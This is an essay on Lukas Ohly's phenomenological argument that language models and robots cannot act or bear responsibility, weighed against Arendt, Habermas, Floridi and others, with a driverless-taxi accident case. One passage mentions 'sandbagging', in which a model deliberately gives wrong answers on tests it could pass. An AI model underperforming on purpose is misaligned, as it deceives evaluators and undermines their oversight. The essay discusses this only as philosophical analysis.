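# Lukas Ohly on whether machines can act and who answers for what they do

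## Who Lukas Ohly is and what he means by action

Lukas Ohly (born 1969 in Frankfurt am Main) is a German Protestant theologian and pastor who writes on ethics, the philosophy of religion and, since the 2010s, robots and artificial intelligence. According to his curriculum vitae, he has been a pastor of the Evangelical Church of Kurhessen-Waldeck since 2000 and an adjunct professor (*außerplanmäßiger Professor*, a title for qualified lecturers without a chair) at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2013. He holds a master's degree in philosophy and wrote his two qualifying theses on euthanasia and on the genetic engineering of human beings. From April to December 2023, he and Gerhard Schreiber led a project on AI text generators for ZEVEDI, a network for responsible digitalisation in the state of Hesse. The project included a conference in Darmstadt that August on how such programs change scholarly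 debate. ZEVEDI's *Discourses of disruptive digital technologies using the example of AI text generators* documents the conference on film.

Ohly taught a seminar on living with robots as early as 2014. In 2019 he published his first book on the subject, *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Ethics of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence"), and a short essay on self-driving cars, "Was heißt hier autonom?" ("What does autonomous mean here?"). A second essay on self-driving cars followed in 2022, and the book *Ethik für ChatGPT* ("Ethics for ChatGPT") in 2024. The fullest statement of his view in English is *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), an article in the Slovak philosophy journal *Filozofia*. In *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten*, a review essay on AI in German-language theological ethics, Tretter (2026) places Ohly's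 work of 2019 and 2024 among the general reflections that supply concepts for the field, rather than the studies of a single use such as nursing or weapons.

Ohly argues as a phenomenologist. Phenomenology, a philosophical method Edmund Husserl founded around 1900, describes how things appear in experience before anyone explains what causes them. To understand what speech is, a phenomenologist asks what people experience when they speak and listen to one another, and leaves aside the physics of sound.

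### Moral agents, responsibility and liability

Whether a machine can act and who answers for the harm it does are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Healthy adults are moral agents, unlike even the most destructive landslides.

Suppose a dog slips its lead and bites a child. The dog caused the wound, but few people would say it did wrong in the way a person does. Its owner may well be morally responsible if she knew the clasp was loose and did nothing about it. Moral responsibility involves at least someone who answers, what they answer for, and whom they answer to. Here, the owner answers to the child and the parents for the bite. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can fall on a person who did nothing wrong. German law makes the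 keeper of a pet pay for the bite even if she took every care.

Before his books on AI, Ohly wrote about the ethics of responsibility in an essay on the sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 Munich lecture *Politik als Beruf* ("Politics as a Vocation"), Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. The journalist Heribert Prantl summarises the difference in an article reprinted in Claudius Verlag's school worksheet *Die Unterscheidung von Gesinnungs- und Verantwortungsethik macht keinen Sinn* (2025). Politicians who follow the ethic of responsibility consider the consequences of their decisions and accept that a good end may require morally doubtful means. Those who follow the ethic of conviction want to keep a clear conscience and blame a wicked world when their decisions turn out badly.

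The distinction is still common in German politics, but Ohly (2017) rejects it in *Die Gesinnung der Verantwortungsethik* ("The Conviction of the Ethics of Responsibility"). According to the abstract, he argues that it is not an ethical distinction, that it rests on a category mistake (treating a thing as a kind of thing it is not), and that Weber's justification of an ethic of responsibility is circular. He then traces the consequences for the debate on refugees, using two examples from theological ethics. On the first objection, Ohly writes on the essay's first page that Weber may really have had forms of political rule in mind rather than ethical concepts. Claudius Verlag sets this sentence as an exercise for pupils.

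Prantl also has doubts about Weber. He writes that nobody knows the consequences of a decision in advance, and that forecasts often follow the interests of those who make them. He also considers responsibility without convictions a contradiction, since it would have nothing to answer to. Ohly's reasons may not be the same as Prantl's. The abstract of the 2017 essay contains a criticism of Weber but no alternative definition of responsibility.

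### Arendt's theory of action

Ohly takes his concept of action from Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born political theorist who emigrated to the United States. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt divided active life into labour, which keeps the body alive; work, which makes lasting things; and action. Ohly chose her because she clearly separates action from everything else people do, and because she saw automation as a danger to politics more than half a century ago. He knows that some readers dismiss her idea of politics as idealistic, but he thinks it can still show what is at risk when AI gains a political "voice". He concludes that AI itself cannot act.

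In Ohly's reconstruction, action is the only basic activity that people carry out without material things between them, and they can do it only together. It presupposes what Arendt calls plurality, the fact that people live together as distinct individuals. By speaking and acting, people also show who they are and set themselves apart from others, which Ohly calls self-differentiation. His own examples are negotiating common interests and going on strike. Negotiation fits because Arendt considers speaking an essential part of acting, and the strike fits because she describes revolution as the birth of freedom.

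In this theory, action is political because people who act together create a public space. Ohly writes that the terms "action" and "freedom" are interchangeable. He means political freedom, which people grant to each other, so a person alone on an island could not have it, however many choices they had. Ohly quotes Arendt's phrase for the relation between people in public, "an equality of unequals". They are equal in that each recognises the others' freedom to be different.

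The most ambitious part of the theory is that action brings something new into the world by interrupting existing chains of causes and beginning a new one. Arendt even calls human beings themselves a beginning, and Ohly observes that she thereby transfers to them God's power to create out of nothing. He finds two grounds for this in her work. First, action happens without material mediation, so it does not have to draw on the causal chains that determine material processes. Second, human beings always exist as a plurality, never as isolated individuals, and they differ from one another in what they do together.

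The plurality of human beings also limits the comparison with God. Before God's creation there was nothing, but a human beginning takes place among people who have already begun, and it cannot last without them. A worker who stays at home in protest has only missed a shift until others turn the absence into a strike. The community in turn consists of people who differ, and each new beginning adds to their differences, so in this account neither the community nor the individual comes first.

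For Arendt, action is so closely tied to speech that it is almost impossible without it. Ohly explains the connection by saying that as soon as someone asks "Why are you doing this?", the person acting has to answer in words.

He also argues that nobody can decide alone to share an opinion with others. If a woman decides to join an opinion, she must already share it, or she would have no reason to join, so her agreement began before her decision. She can justify her agreement afterwards, but that justification comes too late to have caused it. Ohly takes from Arendt the view that looking back in this way is a different practice, the judging of a spectator who surveys the whole, and that actor and spectator are originally different people. On this view, the meaning of an action arises only with the action itself. Ohly concludes that the space in which people recognise each other arises "out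 of nothing".

Ohly's conclusion that the chain of causes breaks is stronger than his argument supports. People cannot identify the moment they came to agree with someone, but friends, newspapers or their upbringing may still have led them to agree without their noticing. The argument is persuasive as a description of experience, since people usually find that they agree rather than decide to. To reach his conclusion about causes, Ohly would need a further premise about how experience relates to causation, which the article does not supply.

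### The objection from material means

Ohly himself asks whether any activity can do without material things. Speech needs sound waves, so if action excluded everything material, two people talking on the telephone or in the same room would not be speaking in Arendt's sense. A parliament that decides to redistribute tax money would not be acting either, because its decision has material consequences. Citing the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Ohly connects this difficulty with the criticism that Arendt's political freedom would have nothing to do with the needs of people who have bodies and can come to harm.

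Ohly answers that action and materiality form a "categorical opposition", by which he means that they are different categories that can both apply to the same situation. People need their mouths to speak, but they don't use them as tools for producing words and normally pay no attention to them. They notice their mouths once something has stopped them from speaking. While people talk, the material side recedes so far that they seem to be in direct exchange.

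To produce is to make something from material for a set purpose. While people who act attend to one another, a maker has to attend to the material. A joiner who ignored the grain of the wood would get a chair only by luck.

Ohly uses tax policy as an example that involves both activities. Deciding how to distribute the money is an action, which members of parliament perform by negotiating and voting, but distributing it is not. They need material for voting too, since they raise their hands or fill in ballot papers, but the paper adds nothing to the authority of the result. When they agree on a secret ballot, Ohly says, it is out of respect for every delegate's freedom, not because they think the paper will affect the outcome. What follows the vote happens outside parliament and is largely technique, involving tax software, forms and rates. Filling in the wrong form changes the tax rate automatically,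 without any negotiation. Ohly supports the division with a remark from Arendt's *On Revolution* about Soviet Russia, where electrification was meant to bring liberation from poverty, and a new form of government, the soviets or councils, was meant to bring freedom.

This answers part of the criticism that he takes from Habermas and Pitkin. Hunger and rent can be the subject of political action, because parliament can argue about them. The example of the secret ballot works less well. A folded paper and a screen hide a delegate's vote from colleagues, while a raised hand reveals it, so the material arrangement helps to secure the delegate's freedom. Ohly could reply that the arrangement is a condition of the vote and not its meaning. But then anyone who cares about political freedom has reason to look closely at material conditions.

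His second example is the supermarket checkout. A machine can register the goods and collect the money without any action taking place. With a human cashier the same processes run, but the shopper and the cashier also recognise each other as free persons. This recognition is separate from the payment, and either can happen without the other. The practical result is the same in both cases, so the difference between them cannot lie in the result.

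Ohly draws the line between action and other activity differently in the two examples. He puts tax administration outside the political arena because it happens outside parliament, yet he finds action at a shop checkout. If two categories can apply to one situation, a tax official who listens to a taxpayer's explanation may be acting as well as administering, and the building they sit in should make no difference. At the checkout, the claim that all action is political holds only if "political" means any mutual granting of freedom, however brief, and the word then covers much more than parliaments and strikes.

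The reply also undermines Ohly's first ground for the newness of action, which was that action does without material mediation and so need not rely on causal chains. If sound waves, mouths and ballot papers are always involved, as he grants, then so are causal chains. He can still say that people who talk do not communicate by means of materiality, in the sense that their exchange is not about it. But that claim is about the meaning of what they do, and it is compatible with every sound and movement having a cause. The newness of action then has to rest on his second ground, the plurality of people who differ from each other and begin things together.

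Ohly himself remarks that there are few examples of action, namely forgiving, negotiating, recognising one another as free and, above all, speaking. Much of what people ordinarily call an act is not on this list, including much wrongdoing. A man who poisons a well, alone and without a word, is a moral agent, and the village will rightly hold him responsible, but he has not acted in the sense that Ohly takes from Arendt. Proving that a machine cannot act in that sense would therefore not settle whether it can do wrong, or who has to answer for the damage it causes.

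## A language model that speaks: can it act?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. It answers questions, drafts speeches and can talk in a synthetic voice. This is a problem for anyone who follows Arendt, because she ties action closely to speech. Ohly concedes that generative AI can now "speak", which is central to her concept of action, though he puts the word in quotation marks. In the third part of his *Filozofia* article, he explains why a machine that speaks in this sense still does not act.

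### Opinions and negotiation

People who share an opinion find that they already agree. Ohly argues that a language model has no such moment of agreement. His evidence is that in 2024, when users asked ChatGPT for its position on a disputed topic, it summarised the opposing views and ended with a balanced conclusion. Its texts had to suit readers who disagreed with one another, so it endorsed none of the opinions it reported.

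Hedging is a habit of a particular product, and its makers can change it. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, points out that developers can set up a chatbot to speak from a predetermined set of values. A chatbot instructed to defend a wealth tax will keep defending it. Ohly mentions Delphi, a research model that gives clear verdicts on moral questions, and replies that its preference comes from "sheer calculation" and not from negotiation. His argument then no longer depends on models hedging and so having no opinion, because any opinion they do give is only calculated.

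The argument then depends on the contrast between calculating and agreeing. Ohly admits that people also form opinions from what they already know and believe, but says that this prior understanding does not determine whom they agree with. Two sisters from the same home can join rival parties. Their shared upbringing evidently did not determine their choices, but their different teachers, friends and luck may have. Training alone does not determine what a model writes either, since its answer also depends on the conversation, and a good objection often changes it. If having causes is enough to rule out agreement, the sisters may not agree with their parties either.

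Ohly could reply that descriptions from different categories can fit the same situation, as when he calls speech both sound waves and an exchange between free persons. The sisters' choices may then have causes and still be free. But the same idea weakens his case against the machine, because a sentence that results from calculation might also be a contribution to a negotiation. He needs a separate reason for never describing a machine's sentences that way.

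Ohly calls a language model "not a member of society itself, but an instrument of production", because it does not grant freedom to anyone. He notes that slave societies also treated human beings as "speaking instruments", as Arendt recalls, so calling something a tool proves little. He replies that masters could treat slaves this way only for purposes of labour or production, which lie outside freedom. The slaves belonged to human plurality from the start, and their masters had to ignore this to dehumanise them.

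The reply is right about slaves. But if people can belong to plurality while everyone with power over them denies it, then the fact that nobody grants a machine freedom is no evidence that it does not belong. Ohly needs to explain how his own judgement about ChatGPT differs from the masters' mistake.

### New results and new beginnings

Ohly also denies that a model can begin anything. He writes that whatever seems new in its output is "an immediate effect of its training data and its program". Mathematics is a hard case for this claim, because when a model solves an open problem, the solution cannot have been in the training data, even if the method draws heavily on that data. If Ohly meant that models only rearrange what people already know, one such solution would refute him.

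Ohly objects that a model's novelty has no place in an "immediate social sphere". For Arendt, novelty is a beginning that people make among other people. By this standard, a proof is a product, whoever writes it. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, and that work was production too. He began to act when he presented the proof, others found a gap and he had to answer them.

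But this defence makes the remark about data and program unnecessary, because Wiles's work at his desk fails the same test without a program. Ohly is left with the claim that a model has no place among people who begin things together. A mathematician who has spent a week arguing with a model over a lemma may doubt even that. To convince her, Ohly has to show that she wasn't arguing with anyone.

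### A voice without a speaker

Ohly approaches this question through the difference between speaking and writing. He observes that Arendt hardly ever commented on writing, and that Plato distrusted it because it helps people forget what they are thinking. Speakers distinguish themselves from others as they speak, but writers transfer their thoughts to a storage medium, and readers may later be unable to tell who first had them.

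A cloned voice takes the separation further, since it speaks without the person whose voice it is. Ohly describes the effect with Husserl's term *epoché*, a suspension of judgement that phenomenologists normally undertake on purpose but that artificial voices force on everyone. Listeners understand the difference between human and artificial speech, but they cannot be certain which they are hearing on the telephone. Human speakers can also exploit this doubt to disown what they said. For example, a mayor who is recorded insulting people can blame a clone. Ohly argues that if it remains unclear who is speaking, the partners in a conversation cannot freely recognise each other, and nobody can say which "self" is setting itself apart.

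This observation about listeners is convincing, but it does not show what the machine lacks. When a bank's telephone system announces that it is an AI, listeners no longer doubt what they are hearing, yet Ohly would hardly say that the system now acts. A daughter whose mother mistakes her for a voice clone is still speaking to her mother. Uncertainty about voices can spoil conversations between people, which is a reason to be careful about where AI voices are used.

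Ohly has also written in German about AI and texts, including a phenomenological essay, "Als was Texte erscheinen" ("As What Texts Appear"), for *KI:Text* (Schreiber and Ohly 2024), a collection he co-edited on what AI text generators reveal about texts. In his book *Ethik für ChatGPT* (2024), he compares communicative action with what AI can do and finds little overlap, according to the publisher's summary. The summary states that AI cannot read, understand or communicate, and that even the meaning of "writing" changes when people use language models. People also endanger their communicative competence and moral judgement, according to the summary, when they compete with machines over texts, appearance and voice. This warning would hold even for readers who think that ChatGPT understands them, because it does not depend on what a machine is.

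### Virtual profiles

Ohly supposes that people distinguish themselves in writing too. A person who returns to a thought in a new situation follows roughly the same structure and identifies with that direction of meaning. Her friends would recognise her in a letter about a garden and in one about a funeral. Ohly says a language model's function is to produce text that is as human-like as possible, and therefore not to stand out.

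A language model can develop an individual profile only through regular use with one person, because earlier exchanges influence the probability of what comes next. Ohly calls the result a virtual profile. If a teacher and a lawyer use the same program for a year, they end up with two profiles, and the differences come from the users. The profile has no self, since it only adapts to its user. The model has no self either, because many people use it at once and it takes on a different profile with each, so that it is, in Ohly's words, different "not from others, but from itself".

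Some research supports him on the last point. Monti reports that researchers' attempts to apply psychological tools to language models have repeatedly failed because the values the models express vary with context. Some of these researchers suggest thinking of a model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, each triggered by particular contexts, rather than as an individual with values.

The many-profiles argument fits a chatbot that adapts to each user separately. It fits less well with an agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue a task over a long time and keeps a record of what has happened. For example, an agent might draw up a hospital ward's rota for a year. It would deal with forty nurses but have one memory, and the nurses would all know that it had refused to swap night shifts since some trouble in March. Ten thousand other agents may run on the same model, but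 that does not make this agent differ from itself, just as sharing a genome does not make an identical twin differ from herself. The agent is what might act here, and it has a single history, so the argument does not apply to it.

Ohly could point out that a technician might copy the memory and run two agents from it, neither with a better claim to be the original. But it is unclear why this possibility should count against an agent that nobody has copied. He could also say that the agent's profile is still only a consequence of its use, by forty users instead of one.

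But people also owe much of their character to others. Ohly raises this objection and replies that a child adapts in her own way because she distinguishes herself from others from the beginning. If she started as a blank, she could never be more than what her surroundings made of her. He says that, as a matter of logic rather than psychology, a causal process cannot produce personal individuality.

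The reply is logically incomplete because it assumes that whatever arises through outside influence stays bound to that influence. A girl whose parents teach her to read may go on to read books they would have forbidden. Ohly would answer that she could do so only because she was already someone. That is plausible, but it is the claim in dispute, and Ohly would need to explain what it means to be someone from the beginning.

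### Two models in conversation

Ohly considers two language models that talk to each other. No human brings individuality to their exchange, yet distinct profiles may emerge from it. Ohly rejects two conclusions that an objector can draw from this. The first, that individuality is just the result of environmental influences, would turn action into a kind of production, in which the environment shapes raw material into a product. The second, that the machines, like people, were individuals from the start, would attribute the miracle of the beginning to a machine merely because it can compose texts.

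He replies that both conclusions judge the ability to act by a thing's characteristics, and that characteristics cannot capture human individuality. He quotes Arendt's observation that when we try to say who somebody is, we end up saying *what* he is. We list qualities he shares with many others, such as being brave, impatient and fond of dogs, and fail to describe the particular person.

Ohly therefore argues that individuality needs a different category. It is something that "happens to her and to us", to the person herself and to those who meet her. He calls this its event character (*Widerfahrnischarakter*, from the German verb *widerfahren*, to befall). His reason is that a person differs from others before anyone can determine how. The parents of a newborn meet somebody in particular, even if they cannot yet name a trait that distinguishes her from the baby in the next cot. Such traits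 emerge later from an individuality that was already there.

Ohly argues that a complete list of a virtual profile's properties at any given time would describe it exhaustively. He adds that it makes no difference whether a model exchanges text with another model or with itself, because the method of turning input into output is the same. Only human observers see two partners in what is a technological unit rather than a community.

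Ohly's other replies depend on this idea. If it is right, it explains why slaves belonged to human plurality whatever their masters thought, and why a child is more than her upbringing. It also does not rest on the limits of 2024's products. A model that took sides, remembered everything and worked for years would still lack event character.

Event character has no properties, so nobody can find it by examining the candidate. The only sign of it is that others experience an encounter with somebody, which some chatbot users report. Ohly says that virtual profiles are individuals only from a human perspective, because people interpret the exchange as if it were human. A slaveholder could have dismissed a slave's individuality in similar terms. To separate the two cases, Ohly would have to appeal to properties such as a body, a birth or the capacity to feel, even though event character has none.

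The phrase "to her and to us" suggests which one matters most, since nothing can happen to her unless she is there to undergo it. Most people believe that a newborn has experiences and that a chatbot does not, and this belief is probably much of the reason Ohly's contrast is persuasive. If so, his argument depends on whether machines can have experiences, a question the article does not discuss.

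### Intention and mutual understanding

Other philosophical arguments reach a similar conclusion without relying on event character, and one of them starts from intention. J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action, since people speak in order to warn, promise or inform. Most philosophers of action follow Donald Davidson in holding that behaviour is an action only if whoever does it intends it under some description. One test of whether a system has intentions is whether we can sensibly distinguish its malfunctions from its deliberate wrongs. A ticket inspector who fines the wrong passenger may have misread a name or wanted to hurt the passenger, but a ticket machine that charges too much can only be broken.

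A Kantian version of the argument adds a reason why machines lack intentions. A bacterium maintains itself and so has a goal of its own, while a watch has only its maker's goals. Language models resemble organisms in that they develop inner functions during training that no engineer planned, but their goals still come from outside. On this view, a system that maintained itself and set its own goals could act, though it would no longer be a mere artefact.

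Unlike Ohly's theory, this argument covers the man who poisons a well alone, because he intends to kill. It also shows what would have to change before a machine could act. But its criterion has become harder to apply. Safety researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model strategically gives wrong answers on a test it could pass, and they try to distinguish this from ordinary error. A defender of the argument can reply that the goal behind the wrong answers came from training, but would then have to explain why goals from training are less a model's own than goals from upbringing are a person's.

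Monti's argument, which builds on Habermas, is closer to Ohly's. Habermas criticised Arendt's idea of politics but adopted her view that people reveal themselves to one another in communication. He distinguishes communicative action, which is speech aimed at mutual understanding, from the strategic use of words to get one's way. Whoever speaks to be understood in this sense claims that her statement is true, that it is appropriate and that she means it. These claims relate her to the natural world, to the social world she shares with her listener and to her own inner life. According to Monti, a chatbot lacks all three relations. Its factual statements come from its training texts, and its expressions of sympathy have no feeling behind them.

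A chatbot also cannot revise its own rules. Monti writes that if the developers ban a word, the chatbot cannot use it, contest the ban or change the norm. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines", which give communicative performances without being communicative agents.

Systems can meet Monti's conditions to varying degrees, and the verdict concerns current systems. For example, if a chatbot could show which training sources an answer drew on, the exchange would come closer to a reasoned dialogue, though still not a reciprocal one. If a robot checked the door before reporting it locked, the objection about truth would be weaker. Neither improvement would affect Ohly's argument, because event character does not come in degrees.

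Schreiber (2024), in *Brave New Bytes*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. He led the ZEVEDI project with Ohly and wrote this introduction as guest editor of the journal's AI texts, which include an article by each of them. He points to autonomous vehicles and weapons and calls for a "post-anthropocentric" theory of agency that no longer uses human beings as the standard and treats human and machine capabilities as complementary. The two disagree partly about what the word "action" is for. Schreiber wants a concept that reflects what machines can do, while Ohly reserves "action" for a relation between people, which greater competence could not bring about.

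### From acting to answering

One can infer from Ohly's premises that a language model cannot be responsible for what it says, but he does not say so in the article. The closest support is his remark that the question "Why are you doing this?" binds an acting person to the word. Whoever acts owes others an answer. The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, contains the word for answer, *Antwort*.

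The inference could run as follows. To be responsible, a being must be able to answer for what it did, as the one who did it, and be bound by that answer afterwards. A language model has no self that could do this, and its virtual profiles are only consequences of its use, so it cannot be responsible.

A chatbot can give a reason for recommending a drug, but a patient who asks again in a new conversation may get a different reason, and nobody can hold the chatbot to the first one. A doctor who gives a reason on Monday has to defend it or take it back on Tuesday. An AI agent with a memory could do something similar, since it could refer back to Monday's answer. Ohly would probably say that the agent only keeps its output consistent, but he could defend this only by appealing to event character again.

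In a passage that Monti quotes, Habermas writes that people become "responsible authors of actions" only when they can exchange reasons with others, because this enables them to account for themselves. If machines do not take part in that exchange, they are not responsible authors.

However, the inference cannot rest only on the claim that machines do not act, or it would clear the poisoner of responsibility too. It has to rest on Ohly's reason for that claim, that a machine has no self. The village can ask the poisoner why he did it, and he has to reply as the man who did. If a machine has no self that could reply in this way, it can neither act nor be responsible, but both conclusions are only as strong as the case for event character. Even if the inference is sound, it clears only the machine. When a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, the company that released it or the clinic that relied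 on it may still have to answer to the family.

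## A self-driving car or a learning robot does harm: who is responsible?

Before he wrote about chatbots, Ohly tried to determine the moral status of robots and AI in his 2019 book *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz*. According to a bookseller's summary, he argues that people do not find in robots what is essential to an encounter between persons. Nobody, he says, can feel lasting shame before a robot or ascribe its ability to learn to a being that learns. He treats these as theological criteria of human status, which in his view engineers cannot replicate. The summary does not give his arguments, so any account of his reasons is a reconstruction.

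### Shame and learning

The claim about shame concerns whom people answer to. A man who steps out of the shower and meets a stranger in the hall is ashamed because somebody sees him. If a robot vacuum cleaner rolls past instead, he may flinch, but the feeling goes once he recognises the machine. If the feeling lasts, he is probably thinking of the people who might watch the recording from the robot's camera. On this reading, "lasting" shame differs from a reflex because it involves recognising another person, and people could never owe a robot an answer.

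To get from shame to responsibility for a robot's harm, Ohly would have to add that only beings who can call others to account can be called to account themselves. Infants also complicate the shame criterion, because parents undress in front of a newborn without embarrassment, yet Ohly considers the newborn an individual from the start. The word "lasting" helps him again here, because a father who screamed at his baby can still be ashamed before her twenty years later. Nobody expects to feel such shame before a vacuum cleaner. A care robot that remembers every harsh word a family spoke to a dying grandmother is a less obvious case, and Ohly would need to explain why shame before that robot would be a mistake.

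Ohly's view of learning affects who can be held responsible. Suppose a young driver takes a bend too fast, skids, and brakes earlier the next day. If she skids there again a year later, her father can tell her that she should have known better. His reproach makes sense only if the same person skidded the first time, learned from it and then ignored the lesson. A car's software may also brake earlier after a skid, but on Ohly's view nobody has learned anything, so there is nobody to reproach.

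This claim also covers the lone poisoner, whom Ohly's argument about action leaves out. The poisoner learned what poison does and used that knowledge. If responsibility requires a learner, he is responsible, unlike the car.

Ohly's later article in *Filozofia* suggests why engineers might be unable to build a learner. If a person's individuality has no properties, no plan can specify it. Engineers already train machines to do things that nobody specified, but Ohly could reply that training still produces only a set of properties. No advance in robotics could refute this reply, so the failures of today's robots are no evidence for it.

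### Moral authorship

*Was heißt hier autonom?* (Ohly, 2019) is about the moral authorship of self-driving cars, according to its subtitle. A moral author is the one to whom a moral decision properly belongs. Ohly's curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf 2025* (Ohly, 2025), lists a second essay, from 2022, whose title translates as "Whom should the self-driving car let live?" Library and publication records for the two essays contain no abstracts, and the titles do not show what Ohly concludes.

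The question in the 2022 title is an old one in the ethics of self-driving cars. In the theology thesis *Autonomes Fahren* (2025), Steenblock, a project manager in the German car industry, traces it to the trolley problem, in which someone at a railway switch can sacrifice one person to save several. Engineers face a version of it when a car must hit either a child or a pensioner. Steenblock cites the view that the German constitution forbids rating one life above another.

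An engineer who writes a rule for emergencies has months to think about it, unlike a driver who swerves in fright. If the car follows the rule, the engineer is a plausible author of the decision. It is harder to say who made the decision when nobody wrote a rule because the car learned its behaviour from data.

The word "autonomous" can make the car itself seem responsible for what it does. The theologian Nicole Kunkel, whose book on weapons Tretter reviews, prefers to call such machines "autoregulative". For her, autonomy means giving oneself moral laws, reflecting on values and taking responsibility, none of which AI can do.

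Ohly is less strict in his *Filozofia* article, where he grants that AI can make decisions. So for him a machine can decide without acting. He warns that autonomous cars and care robots that make decisions compete with the autonomy of members of society. He also warns that individual rights lose their social function when people can no longer attribute statements to anyone. His example is AI that obscures who wrote a scientific or artistic work, but a traffic decision that can't be attributed to anyone raises a similar problem.

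### A taxi injures a cyclist

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis whose software continues to learn from traffic. Over one winter, the software starts keeping well away from parked delivery vans because their doors often open suddenly. One evening, while a passenger reads in the back, a taxi swerves away from a van and knocks down a cyclist, who breaks her collarbone. Nobody wrote a rule for this manoeuvre, and it never occurred in testing.

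Ohly's own conclusions concern only the taxi. He holds that it cannot act, because it is an AI system, and that it is not a learner, even though it is a learning machine, so the cyclist cannot reasonably reproach it. The company may still repair or scrap the taxi, but neither would be a punishment. Steenblock, by contrast, infers that an automated car takes over responsibility for what it does, because on the industry's scale of automation a person in the driver's seat is no longer driving once a level 3 system is on. On Ohly's premises this inference fails, because a person can stop driving without anyone else taking over.

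Ohly sees the designers as makers whose material includes the traffic data. If his view of novelty in AI output holds for the taxi, the swerve only continued a chain of causes that people had started. The designers are therefore among the causes of the swerve, but so is the driver of the van. Ohly's premises do not settle how much care designers owe to cyclists, or whether designers are to blame for an effect they did not expect.

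*A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (Xu, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's point that a system still has designers even if part of the design process is automated. People choose the learning algorithm and the training data, and they decide when the system is ready for release and whether to keep testing it while it learns. They can also document these choices. In the taxi's case, the cyclist's lawyer could ask who decided to let the software go on learning after its release, and whether anyone checked what it had learned about vans.

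The operator put the taxi on that street on a winter evening and could have restricted it to wider roads. If other cyclists had already complained about sudden swerves, the operator had a reason to stop the fleet. None of this depends on whether the taxi is a moral agent. Ohly's account rules out only one defence, that the taxi made the decision and the company merely owns it. It does not determine how to divide responsibility between the operator and the designers, who may work for different firms and blame each other.

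The passenger is a moral agent in every sense, but had no control over the swerve. Manzeschke, in *Können Roboter Menschen moralisch verletzen?* (2024), writes that if a simple tool or automaton has no manufacturing fault, people attribute the harm to its user. Applied to the taxi, that rule would make a passenger who was reading answerable for a manoeuvre they could neither foresee nor prevent. The rule fits simple tools better than driverless taxis. Once the taxi has stopped, the passenger does have a duty to get out and help. One who stayed inside and kept reading could feel ashamed before the cyclist for years.

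### The responsibility gap

If the designers tested the software thoroughly, the operator had received no complaints and the passenger was only reading, the cyclist may find nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. In a passage that Xu quotes, he observes that nobody has enough control over some machines' actions to assume responsibility for them.

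Ohly's claim about learning widens the gap in responsibility. As an apprentice learns to drive, her instructor gradually loses control of what she does, but she becomes answerable for it. As the taxi's software learns, its designers lose control in a similar way, and on Ohly's view nobody becomes answerable in their place. Someone who thinks the taxi can learn in the full sense could at least assign it part of the blame.

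The philosopher Luciano Floridi wants to make the search for a culprit less urgent by widening the term "moral agent". He and Jeff Sanders count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. They call it a moral agent if its actions have morally good or bad effects. The taxi meets these conditions, at least as the cyclist sees it. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how closely one looks. A learning spam filter seems to be an agent to someone who sees only the emails going in and out, but not to someone who can read its algorithm.

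Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?*, explain that Floridi does not hold such machines responsible, because responsibility requires intention. He holds them accountable instead, and proposes measures ranging from maintenance to disconnection and deletion. The human participants are also liable, whether or not they were at fault. The cyclist would get compensation and the taxi would be repaired, but she would not learn whether anyone had wronged her. Fritz and Brandt note that this approach leaves the question of responsibility unanswered.

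They also object to calling technology an agent or a moral agent, and would restrict the term to human beings. In their view, the label is unconvincing both as a description and as ethics, and it makes responsibility harder to trace when many people are involved. Besides Floridi, they criticise the philosophers Deborah Johnson, who denies that machines are moral agents but insists that they are morally significant, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies help to shape how people perceive and decide.

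Their test case is the Volkswagen diesel scandal. A control unit recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test, adjusted the exhaust cleaning so that the car would pass, and switched this mode off in normal driving. Suppliers, managers, authorities and even customers faced questions about their responsibility, and calling the control unit an agent would have given them something else to blame.

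Ohly agrees with the aim. He writes that it becomes dangerous when people blur the concept of action so far that they consider machines capable of it. But responsibility is easier to assign in the diesel case than in the taxi case, because people programmed the control unit to cheat, so investigators could find someone who had intended what it did. Nobody intended the taxi's swerve, so refusing to call the taxi an agent keeps people from using it as an excuse but doesn't identify who is to blame.

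Xu takes a middle position, using the concepts of archetype and ectype from Reformed theology, which mean an original and its copy. God is the archetype and human beings are the ectype, who imitate God's creativity but, unlike God, cannot create out of nothing. Machines are in turn ectypes of human beings, who pass on some of their moral values to the machines they make. A machine therefore has partial moral agency, which extends human moral agency but never equals it. Xu concludes that human beings always remain responsible for a machine's ethical decisions, and that this closes the gap.

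The argument explains where the taxi comes from, but not who should have prevented the accident. Human beings make every artefact, including those whose behaviour nobody could foresee, so knowing that they made the taxi doesn't settle whether the cyclist should hold a programmer, a manager or nobody responsible. Xu objects to Johnson's view of the machine as a surrogate that acts for its user, as an agent does for a client, because a surrogate may get out of control, but a partial moral agent may get out of control too.

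Xu and Ohly both think that engineers cannot build a machine equal to a human being. But Xu allows moral agency in degrees, so a machine can have some of it, whereas Ohly asks whether there is somebody who learns, and the answer can only be yes or no. This makes Ohly's view simpler to apply to the taxi, but it also rules out Xu's way of closing the gap, which relies on the machine's share in human moral agency.

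Manzeschke starts from the person who gets hurt. A slamming door can crush his hand and his cat can scratch him, but neither harms him morally, because moral harm requires a second person who breaks accepted moral rules. He does not consider service robots such as vacuum cleaners agents either. When they injure someone, people look to the manufacturers, and in Germany they claim compensation through a form of product liability. On this account, the taxi harms the cyclist only physically, but its designers also harm her morally if they skipped tests to meet a deadline.

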